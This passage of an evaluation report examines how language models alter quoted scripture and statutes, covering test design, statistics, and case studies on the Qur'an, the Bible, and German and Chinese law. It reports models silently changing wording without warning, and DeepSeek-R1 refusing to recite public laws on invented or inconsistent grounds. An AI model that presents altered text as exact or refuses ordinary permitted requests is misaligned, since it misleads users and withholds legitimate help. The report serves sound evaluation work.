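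Each rule needs checking against the kind of text being quoted. The ellipsis rule ignored fragments shorter than ten characters, so it would skip "shall not", which has nine. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, comes with a normaliser that deletes everything in brackets. That may suit speech transcripts, but in a statute it could delete an exception such as "(other than a tenant)" before the comparison begins.

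Diacritics, the marks added to letters, cause similar trouble. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) reports that Whisper's routine for languages other than English strips vowel signs from Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which distorts the words. In Arabic, the words for "he wrote" and "it was written" can differ only in their vowel marks, so a checker that ignores the marks would treat them as identical. But if the reference prints every mark and the model writes ordinary unmarked Arabic, a checker that compares the marks will find errors in almost every word. Testers can report one result for the letters alone and another for the letters with their marks.

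Spelling rules involve a similar choice. Treating "colour" and "color" as equal is reasonable when checking whether the law's meaning survived, but it hides a change when checking whether the model reproduced an old text faithfully. Numbers are harder to normalise. Kacprzak and Fraś show that, after Whisper's English normaliser is applied, "100, 2, 1, 1." can have an error rate of 400% against a reference with the same numbers written out, because the normaliser removes the commas and runs the written-out numbers together into 10211. A checker for statutes could treat "thirty days" and "30 days" as equal, but it should do so through a short list of tested rules and keep the original text for review.

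A test should report both the strict and the normalised results. The larger the gap between them, the larger the share of the model's errors that are in formatting rather than wording.

Some texts have several valid editions. If the user named one, the checker should compare the output only with that edition. If not, it can compare the output with each accepted edition and keep the smallest distance. It must compare whole passages, because accepting each word that appears in any edition would approve a verse that starts in one translation and ends in another.

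The prompt also determines what counts as an error. Chen and Ou asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not say that the quotes had to be exact, so they note that the results for models without special training reflect how each model interpreted the instruction. A prompt that allows a summary when the exact text is unavailable, like the German one in *GPBam*, creates a similar ambiguity. Testers can remove it by requiring every answer to be labelled "exact" or "summary" and counting only those labelled "exact".

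A single run can also mislead, because sampling changes the wording from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues ran their clinical test three times. The share of claims with at least one acceptable quote was 98.0%, 99.1% and 98.5% for claude-opus-5, and 36.3%, 35.3% and 39.0% for gpt-4.1-mini. Rare errors take more runs to detect. If a model alters a particular verse one time in ten, five independent requests have only a 41% chance of revealing it. Testers should report both the average over all runs and the share of passages altered at least once.

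### Weighing severity

A missing "not" and a missing comma both count as one alteration, so many tests will need a measure of severity. A simple method gives each alteration a weight and divides the total by the number of passages presented as exact:

weighted rate = sum of the weights of all alterations / passages presented as exact

How heavily testers weight serious changes can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose two models each present 1,000 passages as exact. Model A makes 28 minor changes and 2 serious ones, while model B makes 4 minor changes and 8 serious ones. If a serious change weighs ten times as much as a minor one, A totals 48 points and B totals 84, so A is better. If it weighs only twice as much, A totals 32 and B totals 20, so B is better. No weight is neutral, so testers should set the weights before they see the results. They should also publish the counts for each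 class so that readers with different priorities can recalculate the totals.

People who know the texts should judge how serious each change is: lawyers for statutes, engineers for standards, and scholars or clergy for scripture. At least two people should judge each change independently, without knowing which model made it. They need to see the changed word in its surrounding text.

Language models can help sort large numbers of changes, but they may disagree about severity even when they agree on most other things. Zhang and colleagues used a model to judge whether each clinical claim was fully supported by its quotes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 70 cases, the model's kappa with two human judges was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the humans' 0.85 with each other. One of the faults it looked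 for was exaggerated strength, such as "must" in the claim where the guideline has "should". In claude-opus-5's answers, this judge found 40 such cases and a second model judge found 22. A person should therefore check every change to a modal verb, a negation or a number.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all changes are minor. Kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each mark five of 100 changes as serious, with no overlap, they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. Chen and Ou had this problem when two teachers rated how realistic 80 interviews sounded. The teachers' scores were within one point of each other 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.07 because nearly all the scores were high. A severity test should therefore also report how often the reviewers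 agreed on the changes that at least one of them called serious.

### How much a sample can show

A test covers only some of the passages that people might ask for, so its result is an estimate. If a model silently alters 12 of 300 randomly chosen passages, the measured rate is 4%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7%. In a small sample, even a large difference may be due to chance. In Chen and Ou's interviews, the gap between GPT-5.4 (46.9%) and Gemini (40.6%) was only two quotes, 15 of 32 against 13 of 32.

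Finding no errors does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no errors in 300 passages, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.99%. The true rate could still be close to that, which would matter to a service that supplies thousands of quotations a day. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 passages without an error.

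The passages must also be independent, and passages from the same text often aren't. A model that has learned one act badly will probably make errors in many of its sections. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of passages per act and *r* is how strongly errors within an act are correlated. If a sample has 30 passages from each of ten acts and *r* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 300 passages are then equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and finding no errors gives an upper bound of nearly 4% on the error rate. Asking for one verse 300 times provides even less information, because it measures only how reliably the model quotes that verse.

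Testers can handle grouped data with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results and measures how much the estimate varies. Ahmed and colleagues drew from both their training runs and their test orders, so their intervals included both sources of chance. For quotations, a tester could draw whole acts or books first and then passages within them.

To compare two models, a tester should give both the same passages and look at those where only one model failed. Chen and Ou did this for two ways of generating output from the same model. The first produced a valid document for all 55 interviews and the second for 51, so all four disagreements favored the first method. If the methods were equally reliable, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all four favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. That is too high to rule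 out luck by the usual 5% standard. Six disagreements in the same direction would have been enough, at about 3%.

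## Scripture recited from memory

When language models recite scripture from memory, their error rates range from zero to more than 99%, depending on the model, the passage and what the tester counts as an error. The Qur'an is a cleaner test than the Bible because its Arabic wording is fixed, whereas a tester using the Bible also has to check that the model has kept to one translation.

### How often models recite the Qur'an exactly

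Muslims regard the Arabic Qur'an as the word of God, so a changed letter or vowel mark matters even when the meaning stays the same. The text has 6,236 numbered verses, and testers can download verified copies to compare with a model's output.

Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, tested how often language models could reproduce a verse exactly. In the results, presented in November 2025, most of the small open-source models produced an exact match less than 1% of the time, while the best commercial models reached up to 69%. The abstract gives these rates only for groups of models, so it doesn't show which commercial model reached 69%.

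Even the best models therefore failed on about three verses in ten. This is not the rate of silent changes, because exact-match scoring counts a wrong vowel mark, an invented verse and a refusal equally as failures. The team lists fabricated verses, incorrect diacritics and wrong references among the errors models make with the Qur'an.

A small model that scores below 1% may still get most words right, because a single wrong word makes the whole verse count as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got 68% of words right would reproduce a 12-word verse exactly about 1% of the time. To score 69%, it would need to get about 97% of words right. An all-or-nothing score can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models.

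Alghifari and colleagues avoided relying on the model's memory by giving smaller models a tool for querying a database in SQL. The model identifies the verse the user wants and writes a query for it, and the database returns the stored text. In preliminary results, accuracy rose above 95%. The remaining errors could come from queries for the wrong verse or from changes the model makes while copying the result into its answer.

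Maragha (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Model's Qur'anic Recall and Citation*, reported that ChatGPT-5 completed every test verse perfectly, but Maragha had given it the Qur'an's text in Arabic and English. The system received the first four Arabic words or the first five English words of 120 randomly chosen verses and had to return each verse exactly. Maragha removed the diacritics first, so the Arabic score covers only the letters.

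The perfect Arabic score is also a little puzzling. Elnawasany (2026), in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, counted 1,030 verses, or 16.5% of the Qur'an, that share their first four words with at least one other verse. Eighty-eight verses begin "O you who believe". A random sample of 120 should contain about 20 such verses, and their first four words don't identify which verse the tester wants. Maragha's procedure probably gave the system more information or accepted any verse with the right opening. Either way, the procedure tested lookup in a supplied text, so its scores can't be compared with the 69% for recitation.

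### What the altered verses looked like

In 2023, Bhojani and Schwarting's *Truth and Regret* collected 20 answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Bard about the Qur'an's view of misinformation. Only two had no mistakes in citing the Qur'an. One error was in the word order of chapter 17, verse 81, which begins *wa-qul jāʾa l-ḥaqq*, "And say, the truth has come". The Arabic puts the verb "has come" before "the truth", but the chatbots put "the truth" first in all three attempts to quote the verse.

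An English translation would hide the change, since English puts the subject first anyway. The altered Arabic also has a new short vowel at the end of *qul* ("say"), which the grammar requires before the definite article. The sentence is still good Arabic, so only a reader who knows the verse or checks it would notice.

A blogger from WS-DL, a web research group at Old Dominion University, repeated the questions in 2025 for *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran*. Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek answered the original questions without errors, and Gemini quoted 17:81 correctly more than five times. Errors appeared when the blogger reworded the question or asked for more verses.

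| Chatbot | Reference given | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2:116 | Ungrammatical text that appears nowhere in the Qur'an |
| Gemini | 4:25 | A mixture of Qur'anic and other words that matches no verse |
| ChatGPT-4o | 58:14–15 | The words of 63:4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 5:41 | A phrase from 5:42, with "listeners" changed to "they listen" |
| ChatGPT-4o | 18:15 | A phrase from the right verse, without the one-letter prefix *fa-* |
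| DeepSeek | 6:144 | The words of 4:112 |
| DeepSeek | 60:12 | A genuine opening followed by an invented clause |

Most of the text Gemini gave as 4:25 reworks verses 15 and 16 of the same chapter. Verse 15 says that if four witnesses testify against women accused of sexual misconduct, the women must be confined to their houses until they die or God provides another way. Gemini replaced the word for women with a masculine plural and ended the confinement when God grants repentance. A checker who looked only at 4:25 would call the answer an invention, but one who searched the whole chapter would recognize it as an altered quotation with the wrong verse number.

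ChatGPT's errors were smaller. The conversations that WS-DL reproduced as text contain 35 quotations, of which two had altered wording and one had genuine wording under the wrong reference. These counts aren't a reliable error rate, since ChatGPT chose which verses to quote and the blogger was looking for conversations that went wrong, but they do show how errors can go unnoticed among many correct quotations. The blogger relied on memory to recognise the altered phrase from 5:42, but found the missing letter in 18:15 only by comparing every quotation word for word with an authentic copy.

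Spelling also complicates checking, because many Qur'ans use the traditional Uthmani spelling, which differs from modern standard Arabic. *Muslim* (2026), a paper about an Arabic voice assistant, describes a converter that uses 2,290 word pairs to get from one spelling to the other. In one of the WS-DL conversations, ChatGPT began verse 16:105 in modern spelling and finished it in Uthmani. Every word was right, but a strict character comparison with an edition in either spelling would have found a mismatch.

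DeepSeek displayed its reasoning before each answer. Verse 60:12 sets out a pledge by believing women, including promises not to steal or slander, but in its reasoning DeepSeek described it as a verse about "not hiding testimony". The answer then included an invented clause in which the women promise not to conceal testimony. The wrong summary may have led to this clause, although one conversation can't prove it. The reasoning also included a reminder to verify the Arabic, but WS-DL's transcript shows no lookup.

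The false clause came after an ellipsis, which made the quotation look carefully shortened. A program that allows for omissions at an ellipsis would still have caught the error if it searched for the words on both sides.

### The Bible and its competing translations

Ben Kaiser published a small test of 11 models in December 2024. Five prompts asked for exact text from the New International Version (NIV) or the King James Version (KJV). A sixth asked which verse describes the earth being filled with knowledge of God's glory, and every model gave the right reference. Kaiser set the temperature to 0, according to Best of AI's summary, *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), so random sampling should have contributed little to the errors.

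| Passage requested | Exact answers, out of 11 | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| John 3:16, NIV | 10 | Llama 3.3 70B: "one and only begotten Son" for "one and only Son" |
| Romans 6, KJV | 10 | Llama 3.1 8B: "obey the same" for "obey it in the lusts thereof" |
| Lamentations 3:19–24, KJV | 8 | Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Remember my affliction" for "Remembering mine affliction" |
| 2 Chronicles 11:14, KJV | 7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: a new ending, "for their bread was not found" |
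| Obadiah 1:16, NIV | 3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku: "holy mountain" for "holy hill" |

For the verse from Chronicles, the prompt gave the preceding verse and asked for the next one. The other prompts named the passage.

Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every test. Across all 11 models, 17 of the 55 quotations failed. Thirteen of these were recognisable versions of the right passage with altered wording, and the other four were invented or came from elsewhere. No model refused or warned that its wording might be inexact, so the silent alteration rate was 13/55, or 24%. Five passages are too few for a general estimate, and newer models have since replaced all 11, so the test is mainly useful as a historical record and for its examples.

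Several of the failed answers combined wording from different translations. The table below shows GPT-4o mini's answer for Obadiah 1:16 beside the NIV, which Kaiser had asked for, and the English Standard Version (ESV).

| NIV | ESV | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Just as you drank | For as you have drunk | For as you have drunk |
| on my holy hill | on my holy mountain | on my holy hill |
| they will drink and drink | they shall drink and swallow | they will drink and swallow |
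| and be as if they had never been | and shall be as though they had never been | and they will be as if they had never been |

The answer keeps the NIV's "holy hill" and "as if", but takes its opening and "swallow" from the ESV or a similar translation. A reader would probably accept it as a Bible verse, and its meaning is close to the original, but it is not the NIV text the user requested. The "one and only begotten Son" in John 3:16 is a smaller mixture of the NIV's "one and only Son" and the KJV's "only begotten Son".

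The answers for Obadiah suggest that these models were not just paraphrasing. Six models, from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, altered the verse, and all six changed "drank" to "have drunk", the tense used in both the ESV and the KJV. Unrelated paraphrases would probably have varied more. The pattern fits the idea that near-copies of a text compete in a model's memory, but Kaiser did not examine the training data.

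### YouVersion's figures

Bobby Gruenewald, the founder and chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion, has given much worse figures for newer models. The Christian Post's *AI's Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says* quotes him as telling Christian Daily International that the best model "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time", even with the most popular versions of the Bible. For some models the figure was as high as 60%. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) repeated the statement on 29 March.

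The Christian Post's account does not identify the models, prompts, passages or number of trials. It says some of the errors may involve commas or minor changes in wording. Gruenewald defended the strict standard, arguing that every word and punctuation mark matters in a Bible translation. That is reasonable for a Bible publisher, but without a breakdown readers cannot tell how many of the misquotations changed the meaning.

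Counting punctuation also requires a carefully checked reference. In most printings of the KJV, 2 Chronicles 11:14 ends with a colon because the sentence continues in the next verse. Kaiser's reference text has no punctuation there, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer has the colon. That answer failed for other reasons, but a checker that counted punctuation would have marked the correct colon as another error.

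Kaiser's perfect scores for three models are consistent with Gruenewald's figure, because a model that misquotes 15% of passages still has a 44% chance of getting five independent passages right. A fair comparison would need hundreds of passages and the same rule for punctuation.

Gruenewald was still worried in November 2026, warning in an interview with Christianity Today that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not quote the Bible reliably and could change how people understand it (*Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?*, 2026). The summary of Christianity Today's *YouVersion's Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026) describes a fear that chatbots could undo translators' work for a generation. Neither report adds new measurements.

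### Where the wrong words come from

Many of the wrong words in these examples come from elsewhere in scripture. Verses 5:41 and 5:42 of the Qur'an both speak of "listeners to lies", which may be why ChatGPT confused their numbers. Chapters 58 and 63, which it also confused, share a line about people who use their oaths as a cover. In Lamentations, Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced "Therefore have I hope" with "therefore will I hope", which appears three verses later, at the end of the passage.

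Searching for a suspicious phrase may therefore give false reassurance, because the phrase does occur in scripture. Even Elnawasany's verse matcher, which contains no language model, failed in 2 of 124 test cases, both times because one wrong word had turned the input into an exact match for a different verse.

Models also do better on famous passages. Ten of Kaiser's 11 models could quote John 3:16, but only three could quote Obadiah 1:16. The chatbots in the WS-DL conversations tended to make mistakes when asked for more verses, perhaps because they had already quoted the best-known ones. Both results are consistent with the experiments in which models remembered a text better when their training data contained more copies of it. Ten models also recited all 23 verses of Romans 6, so a long passage isn't necessarily hard to recite.

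A model may give a wrong answer about a verse it has learned. DeepSeek gave the words of 4:112 under the number 6:144, then repeated them under the right number in the next item of its list. ChatGPT also gave 63:4 its correct number when the blogger repeated the request. Asking twice can expose such an error, but two matching answers can both be wrong, as when Gemini produced its false 2:116 twice in a row.

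### Why the figures cannot be combined

An average of these results would not describe any real model or user, because the tests differ in nearly every respect.

| Test | Models | Passages | Errors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alghifari and colleagues | Small open-source and commercial models | Qur'an verses | Any failure to match the verse | Under 1% exact for most small models; up to 69% for the best |
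| WS-DL | Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek | Verses chosen by the chatbots | Wrong wording or reference | Seven published examples, no overall rate |
| Kaiser | 11 models from 2024 | Five English passages | Wording that failed the match | 38 of 55 exact |
| The Christian Post, quoting YouVersion | Unnamed | Popular Bible versions | Misquotations, possibly including commas | 15% to 60% misquoted |

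The choice of passages alone can greatly change the measured failure rate. In Kaiser's test, one of 11 models failed on John 3:16 and eight failed on Obadiah 1:16. If nine out of ten requests were as easy as John 3:16 and the tenth as hard as Obadiah 1:16, the models would fail about 15% of the time, but with the proportions reversed they would fail about 66% of the time. To get a useful figure, developers should test the passages that users request and report results for famous and obscure ones separately.

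Multiple-choice scores don't show whether a model can recite scripture, because a model could recognise the right verse among four options and still be unable to write it out. In *IslamicMMLU* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored about 99% on four-option questions about the Qur'an. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, point out that such tests miss the false statements that models make in free-form answers. The task that Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues set in *IslamicEval 2025* is closer to quotation, but it involved detecting and correcting errors in quoted verses rather than reciting them.

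Results for the Qur'an and the English Bible may not apply to other scriptures. The AllFaith Benchmark covers several religions, but the findings in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* concern bias, such as whether models steer users towards some faiths and away from others. Anyone testing recitation of the Hebrew Bible would have to decide whether vowel points and chanting marks count. For the Pali canon of Theravada Buddhism, which different countries print in different scripts, they would first have to choose a script and an edition.

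## Statutes and standards recited from memory

The best language models now reproduce most of the wording of well-known German provisions from memory, but a typical model reproduces little. Older models scored lower in tests on Chinese law, which also show in detail how the recitations went wrong. These tests mostly report average overlap with the official text, not how often models silently change it.

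### German provisions

The recitation task in *GPBam*, from November 2026, tested 32 models on two sets of 100 provisions. The exam set contains the provisions cited most often in the sample solutions to 81 public-law exam cases. The court set contains those that appear in the most German court decisions in an open database. Both sets therefore favour well-known provisions, and models would probably score lower on obscure ones.

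Each time, the team asked the models for the exact wording of a provision, such as section 154 of the code of administrative court procedure. The models had no search tool. The team scored each answer from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, and averaged the scores for each set. The medians below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Exam set | Court set |
|---|---|---|
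| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.7 | 34.4 |
| Median of all 32 models | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were level on the exam set but 20 points apart on the court set, so which model looks better can depend on the choice of provisions. The comparison is slightly uneven because only Claude Opus 5 was run through an agent harness, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. Gemini also lost three answers to server errors, so its averages cover 99 and 98 provisions. Two missing answers could move an average by about two points at most, far too little to explain the gap.

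More capable models do not always recite more accurately. Mistral Large scores 16 on an index of general capability and DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 52, yet Mistral Large recited more accurately on both sets. Training data may explain part of this. Soofi-S-Isar, whose developers gave German text extra weight in training, scored 26.2 and 24.9 on the two sets, while Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar total size, scored 18.5 and 14.3. This difference fits the finding that models better memorize text that appears more often in their training data, but the two models differ in many other ways.

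An average overlap score limits how many answers can be exact. An exact answer scores 100 and no answer scores below zero, so with an average of 89.97 on the court set, at most 89 of Claude Opus 5's 100 answers matched the stored text. On the exam set, the maximum is 74 for Claude Opus 5 and 20 for a model at the median.

There is no matching minimum. Claude Opus 5 could have recited 89 provisions perfectly and 11 almost entirely wrong, or it could have got about one word in ten wrong in every provision. A user would much prefer the first pattern, because a badly wrong answer is easier to spot.

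A model could also lose points for correctly reciting a recent amendment, because the prompt asked for the newest version and the stored text may be older. The stored text for the exam set comes from a copy of the federal statutes dated 9 February 2026. For the court set, it seems to come from the citation database's records, for which *GPBam* gives no date.

Low scores are harder to interpret. The prompt allowed a summary in place of the exact text, so a score of 20 could come from a summary, an invented provision or a badly altered quotation. Even unrelated German provisions share words such as "der" and "oder", so an answer with no recalled wording would still score above zero. The team checked for this kind of problem in a separate essay task, where the sample solution to a different case scored 0. Scoring each recited provision against a different provision would show how much of a 7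 or a 20 is real recall.

Models that recited better also wrote better legal essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the exam set. But giving seven of the models the provisions that the sample solutions cite improved their essays by only two to six points out of 100, so the correlation does not mean that exact recall produces good legal writing.

### Chinese statutes

LawBench, a 2023 benchmark by Chinese researchers, included statute recitation as a memory task. LeKUBE later tested whether models could keep up with changes in the law. Xu and colleagues objected that LawBench's questions often cited statutes imprecisely and left out the version. For *CLaw* (2025), they divided 424 versions of 306 statutes into 64,849 entries, each identified by statute, version date, article and, where applicable, paragraph and item.

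They then tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on two tasks, reciting the text when given its number and giving the number when shown the text.

Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, recited best, with a ROUGE-L of 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also led on BLEU, a translation score that counts matching runs of up to four words, with 0.451. DeepSeek-V3 came second with 0.253, and GPT-4o scored 0.018. Doubao and GPT-4o were much closer on BERTScore, which compares meaning, scoring 0.808 and 0.592.

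Xu and colleagues concluded that models such as GPT-4o convey the gist in other words. That is plausible, but BERTScore can be well above zero for unrelated sentences, and the team did not report a baseline. Refusals also complicate the scores, because OpenAI's o1 often said it could not answer and the team left a separate count of refusals for later work.

One of the paper's summary figures looks too favourable. Doubao's answers needed 47.8 character edits on average, which the paper describes as roughly one error in every eleven characters. At that rate, the average provision would have more than 500 characters, but the longest correct answer in the paper's error analysis has fewer than 100. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the ROUGE-L score of 0.555, so that overlap score is the safer guide.

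The models were also poor at identifying the article and paragraph number of a text. Doubao named the right article 58.8% of the time, and no model did better. Average accuracy across the models fell to about a third of that level when the paragraph also had to be right. DeepSeek-R1 beat Doubao by almost five percentage points at finding the paragraph but came fourth at reciting, so a model's knowledge of where a rule appears is partly separate from its knowledge of the wording.

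A narrower test followed in January 2026. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to quote 3,165 provisions of labour law and related rules without paraphrasing. Their example question gives the law and the article but no version date. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 51,236 labour-law examples to produce their own model, LaborLawLLM.

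| Model | ROUGE-L for recitation |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan-turbo | 0.66 |
| LaborLawLLM | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.42 |
| Doubao-pro-4k | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 |

LaborLawLLM came second to Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo on recitation, although according to the paper's abstract it beat the other models in all task categories. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, since the base model scored only 0.19. LaborLawLLM also got a perfect score on single-choice exam questions about labour law, so a model can evidently pass an exam on the law without being able to quote it reliably.

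### Training models to quote the law

Some developers train their models to recite statutes. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of Chinese legal models, gives the model a statute's name or an article number and rewards it according to the ROUGE score of its answer. The paper describes this as a strict penalty for deviations, but it is not very strict about single words. Dropping "not" from a 20-word provision leaves a ROUGE-L of about 0.97, so the model would earn almost the full reward for reversing the rule.

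Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used a stricter reward that passes a quoted statute only if its exact words occur in the official text. This would catch a "not" missing from the middle of a sentence, but would still accept a quotation that stops just before an exception.

Their model also trained with this reward only part of the time. It was one of six auxiliary rewards, including ones for format and style, which the software switched on one after another. Each stayed on only while the model kept improving on the main legal tasks, such as predicting charges or choosing the right provisions. The software could therefore switch off the reward for exact quotation while the model was still misquoting, because better quotation no longer raised its scores on the main tasks.

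### How the altered articles differ from the law

The error analysis by Xu and colleagues shows DeepSeek-R1's answers beside the official text, so readers can see how each mistake would affect an overlap score. When asked for Article 20(1) of the 2008 Patent Law, the model changed "procedures, time limits" to "specific measures". Under that paragraph, anyone who wants to patent an invention made in China abroad must first submit it for a confidentiality review, and the State Council sets the details of that review.

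The altered sentence still refers the reader to the State Council but no longer mentions time limits, so an inventor planning to file abroad could miss that the review has deadlines. The replacement is a stock phrase in Chinese legislation, which fits the idea that a model fills gaps in its memory with standard legal wording, though one example cannot prove that this happened here.

When asked for Article 20(4), DeepSeek-R1 gave the right paragraph but put the first sentence of Article 20(1) in front of it. It made a similar mistake with Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, reciting all of Article 62 first. The scores below are calculated from the Chinese texts, with each character or punctuation mark counted as one unit.

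| Request | What the model did | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent Law, Article 20(1) | Reworded the second sentence | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Patent Law, Article 20(4) | Added a sentence from Article 20(1) | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Road Traffic Safety Law, Article 63 | Added all of Article 62 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The only answer with false wording gets the highest score. The other two quote the requested text in full and add only other text from the statute, but the additions lower their scores. Testers could tell these errors apart by reporting precision and recall as well as the combined score, because perfect recall with low precision usually means the model added something. They would still need to read the differences, because an answer that drops a "not" can have perfect precision.

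Added text can be hard to notice when it is about the same subject as the real text. Article 45 of the Advertising Law requires internet services and others to stop illegal advertisements that they know or should know about. DeepSeek-R1 recited the article, replaced the final full stop with a semicolon and continued with fines drawn from Article 64. The result reads as a single sentence that states a duty and then its penalty, so a lawyer who relied on it could cite the wrong article for the fine.

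A model can also mix up the numbers of adjacent paragraphs. When asked for paragraph 2 of Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law, DeepSeek-R1 supplied paragraphs 2 and 3 together. It supplied paragraph 4 when asked for paragraph 3 and again when asked for paragraph 4. The model could recite all three texts, so the error was in matching numbers to text. Requesting every paragraph of an article in turn is an easy way to find this kind of error.

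DeepSeek-R1's refusals were unreliable too. It declined to recite a tariff law that predated the July 2024 cutoff it gave, and in another refusal it put the cutoff at October 2023. Its refusal to give the full text of a law on animal epidemics cited unspecified regulations, although the law is public.

### Confusing one version with another

A model can perfectly quote a version of a law that no longer applies. DeepSeek-R1 made this mistake when asked for Article 43(3) of the June 2017 version of the Civil Procedure Law. The correct paragraph makes judges liable for bribery and for bending the law. The model instead gave a rule about parties who disagree with a decision on whether an official should withdraw from a case. Xu and colleagues attribute that text to a 1989 version, but China adopted the Civil Procedure Law in 1991. Their label is probably wrong, which suggests that checkers can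 confuse versions too.

Web search did not reliably solve the problem. The team used the search function on Doubao's website to ask for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law of 27 June 2017. Doubao correctly identified the 2014 revision as still in force on that day but returned the wrong article, a list of the disputes that courts may hear, which was Article 11 in 1989 and became Article 12 in the 2014 revision. In some attempts, Doubao's reasoning included the renumbering, but it still returned the same list.

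The date in the question is ambiguous. The legislature adopted the next revision on 27 June 2017, and it took effect on 1 July, so "the law of 27 June 2017" could mean the version adopted that day or the older version still in force. The commentary on Doubao's answer is based on the older version, while the questions about Article 25 use the same date for a text whose fourth paragraph first appeared in the 2017 revision. Doubao was wrong on either reading, but on other articles the choice of version could determine whether an answer counts as correct. A test question should include "as adopted on" or "as in force on" before the date.

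In the other search case, about the Securities Law, DeepSeek-R1 identified its source as dating from 1998 but used it anyway, on the grounds that two other search results suggested the text had not changed. Agreement among web pages is weak evidence here because sites often copy one another, and old pages stay online after the law changes. It is safer to take the text from a database that records when each version was in force.

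Averages can hide the risk of version errors. The *CLaw* collection contains 424 versions of 306 statutes, or only 118 more versions than statutes. At least 188 of the statutes therefore appear in a single version, so a model cannot confuse them with another version in the collection. Testers should report results for frequently amended statutes separately and compare every wrong answer with all known versions.

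New laws cause a different problem because little text about them may exist when a model is trained. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models without search. Of the ten free-text questions with the lowest scores, four asked which article of a 2022 law on conciliation applied. These questions tested knowledge of article numbers, not wording, but a model that cannot name the right article will have trouble quoting it for a user who describes a situation and asks what the law says.

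### Altered quotations in court filings

A court filing can cite an invented case or misquote a real one. Lawyers and judges can usually expose an invented case by searching for its name. An altered quotation passes that check because the citation leads to a real case, so someone has to compare the quotation with the judgment to find the change.

Existing classifications do not always separate altered wording from other errors. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, has one category for invented sources, such as "Article 1300" of the Chinese Civil Code, which ends at Article 1260. Another covers real provisions that do not apply to the case or that the model misdescribes. A third covers citations to the right article but the wrong paragraph or item. A changed word in a quoted statute would most naturally fall into the second category, where it would count the same as a rule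 applied to the wrong situation.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) defines a stricter measure, which counts a statute in an answer as correct only if its name, number and content are all entirely accurate. The measure counts altered wording as an error but doesn't distinguish it from wrong numbers or invented laws. Reporting accuracy on name, number and content separately would make the measure a useful check on filings.

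*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses deliberately altered quotations to test software that looks for false citations. A language model altered real sentences stating what a court decided. If a sentence contained a limiting phrase, the model had to remove it so that the ruling seemed broader. If not, it had to add one. It could also make other changes, such as reversing the burden of proof or replacing the legal test that the court had applied.

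Suppose a court held that a landlord who acts in bad faith owes the tenant double the deposit. Without "who acts in bad faith", the sentence makes every landlord liable for double. The shortened sentence is still grammatical and still favours tenants, so a tenant's lawyer might have little reason to question it. Constructed examples like this are useful for testing detection software, but not for measuring how often such changes reach a court.

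A count based on published court decisions would probably make altered quotations look rarer than they are, because judges can only write about errors that someone noticed, and invented cases are easier to notice than altered quotations. It may also be unclear whether a model changed the words, since lawyers misquoted judgments long before chatbots existed. Each entry in such a count should include the filed wording, the official wording and any evidence of how the lawyer produced the filing. Without drafts or chat logs, it is safer to record the alteration and leave its cause undetermined.

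### Technical standards, building codes and clinical guidelines

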